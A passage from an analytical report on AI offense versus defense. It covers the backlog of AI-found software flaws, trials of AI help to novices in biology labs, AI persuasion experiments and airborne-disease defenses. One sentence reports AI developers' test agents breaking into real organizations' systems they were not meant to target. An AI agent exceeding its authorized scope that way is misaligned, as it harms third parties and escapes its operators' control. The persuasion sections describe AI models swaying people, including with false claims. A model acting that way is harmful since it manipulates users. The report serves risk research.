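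Public records suggest that many software makers were disclosing more flaws than ever. Publicly known flaws normally get a CVE, a numbered entry in a shared catalog. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organizations in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before the model's release. Defenders now know about these flaws, but each one also gives other organizations another update to test and install. A joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance and two other security bodies, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that organizations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

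### From report to repair

Anthropic scans open-source software and has published the most detailed record of repairs to it. Its models flag possible flaws, called candidates. Six outside security firms try to reproduce some of these, judge how serious they are and write reports for the projects' maintainers. Anthropic also sends some candidates straight to the maintainers without this check. Anthropic (2026) posts the totals on a public dashboard, and a message on Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the numbers from the day the dashboard opened in May.

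| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in the 164 days between the two dates, a little over three a day. At that rate they would need nearly four years to deal with the other 4,458 reports, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more. Some of those reports will turn out to be mistaken or trivial, so the real backlog is smaller. But Anthropic's outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates by November, so many more reports may follow.

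In May Anthropic cautioned against reading too much into the low number of patches, because most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before the details become public, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The first reason is much weaker now. By November, well after those 90 days had ended, maintainers had patched fewer flaws in total than Anthropic had reported to them by May 22. Anthropic also conceded that it was adding work to an already overloaded system. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

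Companies can patch their own code much faster than open-source projects can. In May Anthropic reported that customers using its Claude Security product had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which is generally available and weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes most of the difference in speed to the companies fixing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough because nobody knows whether the two sets of flaws were equally hard to fix. Still, it suggests that people with the time and authority to make repairs can matter more than the best model, which is encouraging for defenders with weaker AI.

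Some security researchers doubt Anthropic's figures. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counts only the repairs in Anthropic's ledger, a public list with an entry for each finding. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 repairs, and Poireault (2026) reported the same number in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. In September, when the dashboard already showed more patches (421) than the ledger (202), Garrity (2026) wrote in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the figures didn't reconcile. By either count, maintainers had repaired only a small part of what the models found.

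Garrity also questions how good the reports are. Anthropic's dashboard counts 94.2 percent of reviewed candidates as real flaws, but that includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical in severity and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. Of the 34 published reports to cURL from a newer Anthropic scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, cURL's maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws, and hadn't yet assessed the other nine. Mistaken reports take up maintainers' time, which is already the bottleneck.

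The ledger's duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so Garrity seems to misread the rise when he takes it as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for his point.

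Bruce Schneier, a security expert who has long criticized the industry's marketing, also distrusts the program. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objects that the company withholds details and expects people to trust it, and he denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but doing so makes its claims hard for others to check. AISLE's replication gives limited support to his claim about Mythos Preview.

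### Attackers and the patch gap

A flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, shows how long the patch gap can last even when a strong model has found it first. An Anthropic researcher reported the flaw, and Claude wrote a working attack that could take complete control of some servers over the internet without a password. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that kernel developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but that Ubuntu and Red Hat, which distribute two widely used versions of Linux, still listed their systems as vulnerable on October 31.

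Attackers appear to have noticed the flaw, since the security researcher Marcus Hutchins saw what looked like scans for it. He also found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection involved. Hackaday hadn't seen mass attacks by early November, and suggested that the flaw might be harder to exploit than its severity rating implied. Administrators who couldn't patch yet could switch off the feature or block the unusual packets that an attack requires, neither of which needs AI.

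The cost of finding such flaws has fallen sharply. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel for ten days in October and produced 948 working attacks, each of which gives an ordinary account full control of the machine. Hackaday puts the cost at about $1,279 per attack and notes that a well-known hacking contest has historically paid $20,000 for one. An intruder must already be running code on the machine to use these attacks, so they are dangerous mainly in combination with other flaws. OpenAI is reporting the flaws and submitting fixes, starting with the most critical. If a criminal group had run the same model first, the kernel's developers would have had to find and repair nearly a thousand flaws without OpenAI's reports.

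So far, few attackers seem to have used the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November and knew of attacks on only two of them. Garrity reads this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attacks would also be rare if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them and users installed the fixes. The count also leaves out undetected attacks.

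### How long the head start lasts

The defenders' head start ends when attackers get models of similar ability, most likely by downloading them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind closed ones. AISI estimated in July that two leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Counting from the start of Glasswing on April 7, a lag of four to seven months would end between early August and early November, though some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. Kimi K3's weak results on the Chrome flaws suggest that the lag could be longer.

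Organizations often take months to install a fix. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2024 examined how organizations dealt with flaws that attackers were known to be using. Organizations took about 55 days to repair half of them after a fix became available, and about 8 percent were still open after a year. Attackers usually began scanning the internet for such a flaw within about five days. Half of the affected systems therefore stayed unrepaired for about 50 days or more after scanning began, even though these were the flaws organizations had the most reason to fix quickly.

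A four-month head start can be long enough to fix one flaw and get the fix to half of all users. If maintainers take two weeks to write the fix, distributors take another two to pass it on, and half of all users install it within 55 days after that, the total is 83 days. This estimate leaves out the time a report waits for review, and most of Anthropic's findings were still waiting in November. It also leaves out the other half of users. If 8 percent of the 2.1 million servers that Hutchins found stayed vulnerable for a year, 168,000 would still be open to attack.

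Finding a zero-day may take a strong model, but an attacker with a fairly weak one can exploit the patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation, because the fix points to the flaw. The attacker then has to build a working attack before the defender installs the fix. The defender's better AI may have found the flaw and written the fix, but it can't make a hospital install the fix sooner if the hospital allows changes to its systems only once a month.

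Automatic updates can make the gap much shorter. A browser such as Firefox can update itself on most people's computers, and a company such as Cloudflare can protect its customers by repairing its own servers. The gap is longest where somebody has to decide to install the fix.

### Organizations that install fixes late

In 2025 Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone looked at trailing-edge organizations in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. They think some well-equipped companies may get the provably secure software that optimists often expect AI to bring everywhere, but that most companies are in a different situation.

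They argue that a small firm can reasonably neglect security as long as attackers have little to gain from attacking it. Cheap AI can make such firms worth attacking even if their defenses are no worse than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacking a small firm costs $10,000 in skilled labor and brings in $4,000 on average, so the attacker loses money. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack makes an average profit of $3,500, and there are a great many small firms to attack.

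AI also shortens the time attackers need to turn a newly published flaw into an attack. Murphy and Stone therefore think that organizations with lagging security will have to patch faster than today's best defenders do, or use software that can withstand a delay in patching. This is a problem of adoption more than of AI quality, and it would remain even if every organization had access to the strongest model.

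The access programs only partly suit the weakest organizations. Applicants to Anthropic's program have to prove that they have certain security controls, which these organizations are least able to do. They can still use Anthropic's generally available models to look for flaws in their own code, but many of them own little code. OpenAI has addressed the problem more directly. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published in September, announces a $1 billion commitment to subsidized access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. Training and support may do more good than the models, since these organizations are mainly short of staff.

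Another approach is to repair old software without making customers upgrade it first. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that IBM and Red Hat have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java components. The companies rewrite each fix to suit the older version that a customer still runs. Organizations outside the program have to wait for the public release. The companies haven't named the components or said how serious the flaws were, so outsiders can't yet judge how much the work has achieved.

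### Other advantages a defender may have

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, argue that defenders can impose delays on attackers even without having the better model. An AI attacker is fast, but it has to act on machines that the defender owns. Suppose an attacker needs a million guesses to find a password. At ten guesses a second, this would take about 28 hours. If the system allows only five guesses an hour, it would take almost 23 years, however intelligent the attacker is.

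A limit like this is a good example of armor that a weaker defender can use. But an attacker can get around it by spreading guesses over thousands of accounts, stealing a password, or using a flaw, such as the one in the Linux kernel, that lets them skip the login altogether. Delays also annoy legitimate users, so companies tend to keep them short. During an attack, a delay helps only if a person or a program uses the time to respond.

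Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts more weight on keeping up with AI-enabled threats. In an assessment published in May 2025, it predicted a divide by 2027 between systems that keep pace with them and a large number that become more vulnerable. The NCSC has long recommended basic measures such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help people notice an intrusion. Anthropic recommended the same measures in its May report because they work even if a particular patch arrives late. The case for them is that an attacker who gets past one barrier still has to deal with the others, and a defender doesn't need the best AI to set them up.

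The case against relying on the basic measures is that the advice is old and many organizations still haven't followed it. Even technically skilled organizations are vulnerable, and ordinary defenses can fail against a frontier model. In 2026, AI developers' test agents got into the systems of several real organizations that the developers had not meant to attack. But the NCSC's divide doesn't have to be permanent. If suppliers turned the basic measures on by default, small organizations would be safer without doing anything.

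Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studies subversion, argues that AI suits defenders better than attackers. Hackers have to enter a system and stay there unnoticed, which requires deception, and he thinks AI is poor at deception. Detection requires finding unusual patterns in large amounts of data, which AI does well. Some evidence supports both parts of his argument. The NCSC found that attacks by current models tend to be noisy, and Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after an attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

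The argument is weaker where an attacker doesn't need to deceive anyone for long. Someone who wants to destroy data or shut down a power station may not care about being discovered an hour later. AI may also get better at deception, and attackers can train models to be less noisy. People learn to ignore a detection system that raises too many false alarms. Detection also has to lead to an effective response, and the better model may have the advantage there, as Opus 4.6 did when it outperformed alias2-mini on the simulated company network.

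## Trials of AI help with biology and persuasion

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens and phishing out of their model of offense and defense. Both target people, who can't be patched the way a server can. Researchers have studied AI's effect in these areas by giving it to some people, withholding it from others and comparing the results. Most of the experiments have no defender, so they mainly measure how much AI helps the attacker. A defender with worse AI would have to make up for the attacker's gain some other way.

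### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of AI help with biology ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). The participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that model the production of a virus. Nobody told them how to do the tasks. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The graders didn't know which group the work came from.

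The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five with internet access but no AI (6.6 percent). With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its biggest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059).

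Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But the estimate fits another pattern in the data. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group got that far.

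The result surprised most experts. In a survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would finish. They had some reason to expect a big effect, because AI already did very well on written tests. In a post published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organizers notes that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to the organizer, several people lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing the result.

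### Why the result settles little

The tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected, and few people finished them. As a result, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 percent chance if AI tripled them. It was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect, though it would probably have detected a very large one.

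The models are also old. Participants started with models such as o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. Model errors caused some of the participants' failures. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong."

Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), who work with RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, looked for such errors in the AI group's chats and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They concentrated on a core task that required planning and then manual work. The original analysis had counted 56 people as getting the first part of the plan right, and only 12 finished the task, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. But according to the notebooks,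 only 29 had taken a workable plan into the laboratory. Among those 29, the success rate at the manual stage was up to 41 percent, not 21 percent. Some of the others might have failed even with a good plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found, and that the 2025 models were much worse at handling badly written questions than the 2026 models. They expect that repeating the trial with newer models could show a larger effect. Nobody appears to have published a repeat yet.

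AI makes a bigger difference when the work is all on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI, again mostly mid-2025 models, were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that this multiplier reflects a low starting point, since accuracy rose from about 5 to 17 percent. Still, novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

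The AI often did better alone than novices did with its help. Hindustan Times reports that on one virology test, experts averaged 22 percent, novices with AI 28 percent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 percent. The novices evidently weren't using the models as well as they could. That gap could shrink as people gain experience with AI, even if the models stop improving.

Developers also run trials on their own models. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic described trials with 33 biologists who had doctorates. Written plans by those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. But the participants were experts, who may be more dangerous than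 novices because they need less help. The METR post says laboratory trials with teams of experts would be much harder to design than the one with novices, and urges researchers to start piloting them now.

### Defenses that the biology trials left out

Of these studies, Zhang and colleagues' came closest to testing a defense, through the safeguards built into its models. In that study, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses. This suggests that refusals by mid-2025 models weren't much of an obstacle, though the figure is self-reported and companies have since strengthened their safeguards.

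The trial by Hong and colleagues was easier than a real attempt. They removed the filters. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants didn't have to place a DNA order that a company could refuse. An attacker would have to get past that barrier and then link the separate tasks into a complete process, which the trial didn't require.

Forecasters also seem to think that laboratory skill is only part of the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports their prediction that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. That is still a serious increase, but it is a judgment, and forecasters in the field had just overestimated the trial's completion rates by a wide margin.

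### AI against champion debaters

Persuasion experiments are easier to run than biology trials because they take minutes and need no laboratory, and they have found much larger effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at Oxford, AISI and other institutions. In all, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, for comparison, an AI that chatted about a neutral topic.

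In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to competitive debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The best performers could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average attitude shift, in points, compared with the neutral chat.

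| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours of paid time preparing. Their coaching was another eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. (The last row compares them with the AI in the same experiment. By that measure, they had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching.) No human persuader scored above the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

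The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers increased giving by 6.6 percent of the bonus and the AI by 21.3 percent.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, about ten months after the conversation for most of them. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their attitudes, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. An AI would probably have to keep talking to people to change public opinion permanently,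 though nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. But an attacker trying to get a password or a signature needs the effect to last only a few minutes.

### A speed limit that closed the gap

The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

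Capping the length and speed of messages is the closest thing in the study to a defense that a weaker defender could use. A website could impose the cap without any AI of its own, and this would remove the attacking AI's advantage over a skilled human, much as a limit on password guesses slows any hacker, however intelligent. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once. An attacker who runs the chat service can also ignore the cap.

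The participants were poor at protecting themselves from false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly people felt they had been lied to. False claims also persuaded people about as well as true ones.

### Can an AI helper protect the target?

The targets in these conversations never had AI help, though the persuaders may have. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin proposes that a person helped by a loyal and only slightly weaker AI could resist a stronger persuader. The persuasion results suggest reasons for and against this.

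Checking facts may not require the strongest model, which favors the defensive approach. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' messages with an automated system that picked out claims and searched the web for evidence. A similar tool could run during a conversation and warn the person about false statements. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that an earlier study by Hackenburg's team found that persuasiveness depended mainly on how many facts a response contained, not on model size or personalization. If that also holds for AI helpers, a slightly weaker helper could supply nearly as many facts against the persuader's position as the persuader supplies for it.

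A persuader can mislead people using only carefully selected true statements, and a fact-checker would have nothing to flag. A helper would have to notice what the persuader had left out, which is harder. The evidence on personalization is mixed. One study that *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites found that messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects. If tailoring works, an attacker who knows a lot about the target gains an advantage that a fact-checker can't remove.

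Some experiments have tried to protect people from persuasive AI, mostly by preparing them beforehand. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned some participants to see a general warning before they talked to an AI that was trying to change their views. In one of its studies, another group also learned the AI's specific motives. The intervention helped protect participants. It would be easy to copy because it needs no AI on the defender's side, but people may pay less attention to the warning after seeing it many times.

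*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a longer lesson, in which people played the part of a language model in training. They then faced persuasive AI agents in several scenarios, including one with a hotel agent. Their odds of being persuaded were 42 percent lower than those of people who hadn't had the lesson. If half of the untrained people were persuaded, for example, about 37 percent of the trained people would be. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), so the true effect could be much smaller.

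*AI Watchdog* (2026) comes closer to Buterin's idea because it gives people an AI helper that flags manipulation during a conversation. Each participant saw 28 messages from a chatbot, ten of which used manipulative techniques that the researchers had scripted. The study measured whether participants noticed the manipulation and, separately, whether they went along with it, since a person can recognize a sales trick and still buy the product. But the scripted manipulation didn't adapt to the helper. A stronger persuader would try to word its messages so that the helper missed the manipulation, or tell the person that the helper was wrong.

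None of these experiments pits a weaker helper against a stronger persuader, so they don't show how far behind the helper can be and still protect people. Researchers could test this by rerunning Hackenburg's conversations, giving some participants a helper as capable as the persuader and others a model six or twelve months older, and telling the persuader that the helper is there. Buterin suggests scam protection as a natural market for such tools, and losses to scams would be a more objective measure of success than a rating from 0 to 100.

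### Volunteers and determined attackers

The people in these trials differ from the attackers who worry researchers most. Hong's novices couldn't study the tasks outside their sessions or ask anyone for help, and they stopped after eight weeks. A determined attacker could spend years, recruit someone with training and switch to each new model as it came out. The METR post warns that the trial may understate what AI can do for such a person, partly because participants were slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work.

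The persuasion trials may overstate the danger because they paid people to sit through the conversation, whereas a real target can leave. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that an AI has to reach people before it can persuade them, and that platforms could make this harder by verifying users' identities. But an attacker can choose whom to approach and, if that fails, try someone else.

An average effect is a poor guide to safety when an attacker can approach many people and needs to fool only one. Suppose a trick works on 5 percent of a company's employees, and training cuts the odds by 42 percent, as in the role-playing experiment, so that the trick works on about 3 percent. If the attacker approaches ten employees and each attempt is independent, training cuts its chance of fooling at least one from 40 percent to 26 percent. If it approaches a hundred, the chance falls only from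 99 percent to 95 percent. A company can reduce the risk more by requiring two people to approve any large payment, because the attacker then has to fool both.

Trials also take too long to keep up with the models. According to the METR post, a team of four took more than a year to set up and run the laboratory trial, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way. The organizer proposes running such trials about twice a year. Hong and colleagues published their results nearly eight months after the trial began. If downloadable models lagged the frontier by six to ten months in biology, as they did in cyber tasks, anyone could by then have downloaded models about as good as the ones the participants started with.

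## Protection of bodies, buildings and infrastructure

A company can start requiring two approvals for a payment tomorrow, but protection against airborne disease takes longer because people must first manufacture and deploy filters, lamps, tests and vaccines. The evidence about these measures comes from laboratory measurements, trials against natural diseases, and records of how long past rollouts took, not from contests between AI systems.

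### Why biology seems to favor the attacker

Much of the recent case that biology favors offense goes back to the RAND study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues. As *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes it, they found five differences between attackers' and defenders' positions, and four of them favor the attacker:

- A pathogen multiplies by itself, while people have to discover, test, approve, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.
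- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Vaccine doses for billions of people, stockpiles and response teams cost billions, and some of those costs never end.
- An attacker can pick one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens or engineer a new variant, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- An attacker can fail many times and try again, while a single pathogen that gets through could cause a global catastrophe.

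The fifth difference favors defenders. Governments, universities and drug companies have more money, better equipment and open access to research, while attackers have to work in secret.

These reasons to expect an offensive advantage don't measure it, but the costs suggest how large it could be. If a pathogen cost $500,000 and the vaccination campaign against it cost $5 billion, defense would cost 10,000 times as much as offense. Rich governments could afford that against a lone attacker, but an attacker who spent $5 million on ten different pathogens would force them to spend $50 billion. A defender with worse AI than the attacker is in an even weaker position, because better AI could give the attacker some of the knowledge and tools that are now the defender's one advantage.

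In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also concludes that biology favors attack. He argues that pathogens spread rapidly on their own, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people, so much of the damage happens before they can respond. He supports work on better defenses, including air purification, but expects little from them for now. He is more hopeful about software, where he thinks defense might keep up with AI attacks.

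Amodei would therefore rely mainly on prevention. Anthropic runs filters that block answers about biological weapons, and for some models they account for close to 5 percent of the cost of answering users. Amodei also supports mandatory screening of DNA orders. In an MIT study that he cites, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes an August 2026 RAND plan with nine mostly preventive measures. One idea from RAND's team is to give only legitimate scientists access to the biological data that attackers could most easily misuse.

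Filters on AI models do little for a careful developer whose rival is reckless, because they work only if every company with a capable model pays for them. Amodei worries that companies will drop them to save money. This is the same alignment tax that protective technology was supposed to make less important. DNA screening is better in this respect because it hinders attackers whichever AI they use, unless they can make the DNA themselves.

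### Defenses that work without identifying the pathogen

Air filters and far-UVC lamps are a good reply to Amodei's point about speed. Vaccines and treatments have to catch up with a pathogen after its release, but filters and lamps can already be running when it arrives. A filter catches particles because of their size and stickiness, so nobody has to identify the pathogen first. Far-UVC lamps use a short wavelength of ultraviolet light that damages microbes but barely penetrates human skin or eyes, so they can run while people are in the room.

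Defenses like these remove most of the attacker's advantages on RAND's list. An attacker no longer gains much from having 1,500 pathogens to choose from, or from using a new one that spreads faster than doctors can study it. The cost is still high, but the same equipment works against every airborne disease and prevents colds and flu in the meantime.

Air deserves this attention because breathing is the route into the body that is hardest to protect. *The Four Pillars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the lungs have a large surface area and that nobody can go long without breathing. Food, water and surfaces are easier to sterilize than air. Rich countries have largely stopped waterborne disease, but respiratory diseases still cause pandemics there.

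### Buterin's calculation

Buterin's ten- to twentyfold estimate in *My response to AI 2027* is the product of three factors. He suggests that better air could cut transmission 4 times, that telling infected people immediately could cut it 3 times, and that simple ways of strengthening the immune system in the nose and lungs could cut it 1.5 times. Multiplied together, these make

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

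He concludes that even measles could no longer spread. Epidemiologists usually put the reproduction number (R0) of measles between 12 and 18. If it is 15, each case would infect 15 / 18 ≈ 0.8 other people, and an outbreak would die out.

The margin is small. If the R0 of measles is 18, each case still infects exactly one other person on average when all three measures work as Buterin hopes. The table gives the results for less optimistic factors. The last column uses an R0 of 3, roughly that of the original strain of Covid-19.

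| Air | Detection | Immune measures | Combined | Measles (R0 = 15) | Early Covid-19 (R0 = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 18 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 0.6 |

Protections that cut transmission by factors of 2, 2 and 1.2 would slow measles to about the rate at which Covid-19 first spread. The same protections would have stopped Covid-19. Modest protection could therefore end many natural epidemics, but an attacker could choose a pathogen as contagious as measles.

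Protection that fails to stop an epidemic still slows it. Suppose one person starts an outbreak and each round of infections takes five days. If each case causes 15 new infections, a single round reaches a million people after about 26 days. If protection cuts that number to 3.1, it takes about 61 days. The extra five weeks would help if a vaccine were nearly ready, but not if work on one had yet to start.

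### What clean air does

Clean air is the best supported of Buterin's three factors, and in a laboratory its effect can far exceed a factor of 4. In 2022 British researchers led by Ewan Eadie continuously sprayed bacteria into a room-sized chamber and switched on far-UVC lamps. The lamps reduced live bacteria in the air by more than 98 percent, a factor of about 60.

Studies of occupied buildings have had mixed results. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues compared Covid-19 cases in more than 10,000 Italian classrooms, about 300 of which had mechanical ventilation. With the strongest ventilation, students' risk of infection was at least 80 percent lower. But the study was not randomized, so the schools with ventilation may have differed in other ways.

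In the most relevant historical case, the American engineer William Wells put ultraviolet lamps in schools near Philadelphia. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13 percent of the susceptible children in protected classrooms caught the disease, compared with about 54 percent in unprotected ones. That is a roughly fourfold reduction, which is what Buterin assumes. Later trials in rural New York and in Britain did not reproduce this result. The New York children sat close together on school buses that had no lamps, where infection could still spread.

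A randomized trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of four Australian nursing homes, reported in 2025, was also disappointing. There were about 9 percent fewer respiratory infections in the periods with lamps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lamps didn't cover the bedrooms, where staff and residents are in close contact.

These results fit together if clean air works well in the rooms that have it and does nothing elsewhere. If p is the share of infections that would happen in treated rooms, and treatment prevents three-quarters of those, transmission falls by a factor of

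1 / (1 − 0.75p)

If every room is treated, transmission falls by a factor of 4. The factor drops to 2.5 if four-fifths of infections happen in treated rooms, and to 1.6 if half do. If half of all infections happened in rooms without lamps, even perfect lamps couldn't do better than a factor of 2. To get Buterin's factor of 4, people would need clean air at home and on the bus as well as in offices and schools.

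Unlike natural diseases, a pathogen could also be designed to get past a building's defenses. Its designer might choose one that spreads mainly within families or by touch, or that survives longer in the air, and none of the trials tested that.

### What detection does

Buterin's factor of 3 for detection requires passive tests to find infections within hours and infected people to then stay away from others. Fast detection would help a great deal because people often spread a disease before they feel ill. A 2020 study led by Xi He estimated that 44 percent of Covid-19 transmission happened before symptoms appeared.

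Whether people would cooperate is less certain. In British surveys that Louise Smith and colleagues reported in 2021, only about 43 percent of people with Covid-19 symptoms in their household said they had fully isolated. If 43 percent of infected people isolated as soon as they became infectious and infected nobody, while the rest changed nothing, transmission would fall by a factor of less than 1.8. A threefold reduction would require two-thirds of infected people to isolate perfectly. More people would probably isolate if the disease were much deadlier, and sick pay would help those who can't afford to stay home.

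Sequencing wastewater or air can show that a pathogen is in a city, so people know when to start testing, isolating and making vaccines. It can't show who is infected, so it doesn't by itself reduce the number of people each case infects. In San Diego, Smruthi Karthikeyan and colleagues found new variants of the Covid-19 virus in wastewater up to 14 days before clinical testing did. If cases double every three days, a response that starts 14 days earlier faces about 1/25 as many cases.

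Those researchers knew which virus to look for. The usual test, PCR, copies a known piece of genetic code until there is enough to measure, so it can't find a pathogen nobody has seen. Buterin wants sequencing that reads whatever genetic material is present. This is harder because a new virus may make up a tiny fraction of the genetic material in sewage, and somebody still has to decide whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous.

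In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (2025), Patel, Milton and colleagues at RAND describe a "silent" scenario, in which a pathogen infects much of the population before visible symptoms appear. Clean air would slow such a pathogen even if nobody knew it was there. But without sequencing, nobody would isolate or start work on a vaccine until it was too late.

### What immune measures do

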